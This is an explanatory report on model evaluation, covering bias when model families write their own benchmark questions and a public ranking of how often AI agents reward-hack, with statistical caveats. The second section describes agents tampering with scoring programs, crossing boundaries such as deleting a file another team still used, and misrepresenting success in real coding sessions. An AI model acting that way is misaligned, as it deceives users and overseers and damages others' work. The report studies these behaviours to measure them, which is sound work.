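The English computer science questions covered the most model families. The table compares how well each family answered questions written by its own member and those written by other families.

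| Family | Own questions | Others' questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 93.6% | 91.0% | +2.6 |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 87.0% | +1.8 |
| Doubao | 88.8% | 87.3% | +1.5 |
| Llama | 83.3% | 82.3% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 91.5% | 90.8% | +0.7 |
| Grok | 92.7% | 92.6% | +0.2 |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 89.5% | −3.1 |
| Claude | 79.0% | 88.1% | −9.1 |

Most families did slightly better on their own questions, but Qwen and Claude did worse. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a family that writes harder questions will seem to be at a disadvantage on them. Qwen and Claude did write the two hardest suites. On Qwen's questions the average score for all models was 84.6%, so Qwen's 86.4% was above average and the apparent disadvantage disappears. Difficulty doesn't fully explain Claude's result, because the average on its questions was 85.7%. (Both averages cover only questions with an objectively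 checkable answer.)

These gaps are small compared with the 47.7-point range on SSP-Bench, but a bias of two or three points could still change the order of models with close scores. The safest choice is to generate the prompts with a model from a family that isn't among the candidates.

Badly written questions are another reason to check generated suites. Automatic checks rejected 3.5% of the questions written by GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those written by a Qwen model. When more of a model's questions were rejected, its remaining questions also tended to separate strong models from weak ones less well. The correlation was −0.62, which is only suggestive because just six models wrote questions. How well a model answered questions was only loosely related to how well it wrote them.

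### A public ranking of cheating agents

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by running programs and changing files. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent passes the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often they do this.

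Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves and keep them private so that developers can't train models on them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each version of a scenario runs five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

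| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

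With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheats in one of them and never in the others scores 4%. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario, as could the gap between Fable and Gemini 4 Neon. Repeating each version five times doesn't help much, since the repeats cover no new situations.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. To reach 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of its score would be only about 10 points, even if it always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest. The difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 is less certain, because they are only 12 points apart and two scenarios' worth of cheating adds 8 points. Results for each scenario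 would allow a paired comparison, which might settle it.

A cheating rate also depends on how testers recognise cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that they usually rely on people or judge models, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The program reliably detects the use of planted loopholes, but an agent may find others that nobody planted.

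These rates don't measure how often an agent would cheat at ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, but it covered a different mix of models and a narrower kind of behaviour.

Some people conclude from the ranking that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones, a view repeated in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). An Anthropic study from August 2026 gives this some support. InternetUA describes it as finding that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the study concerns the effects of training, and the tracker's scenarios don't test whether the agents that cheat most on small tasks also do the most damage on important ones.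 The ranking gives the carmaker a strong reason to look closely at any agent that cheats in half of its runs, but only a weak reason to prefer a score of 1% to one of 4%.
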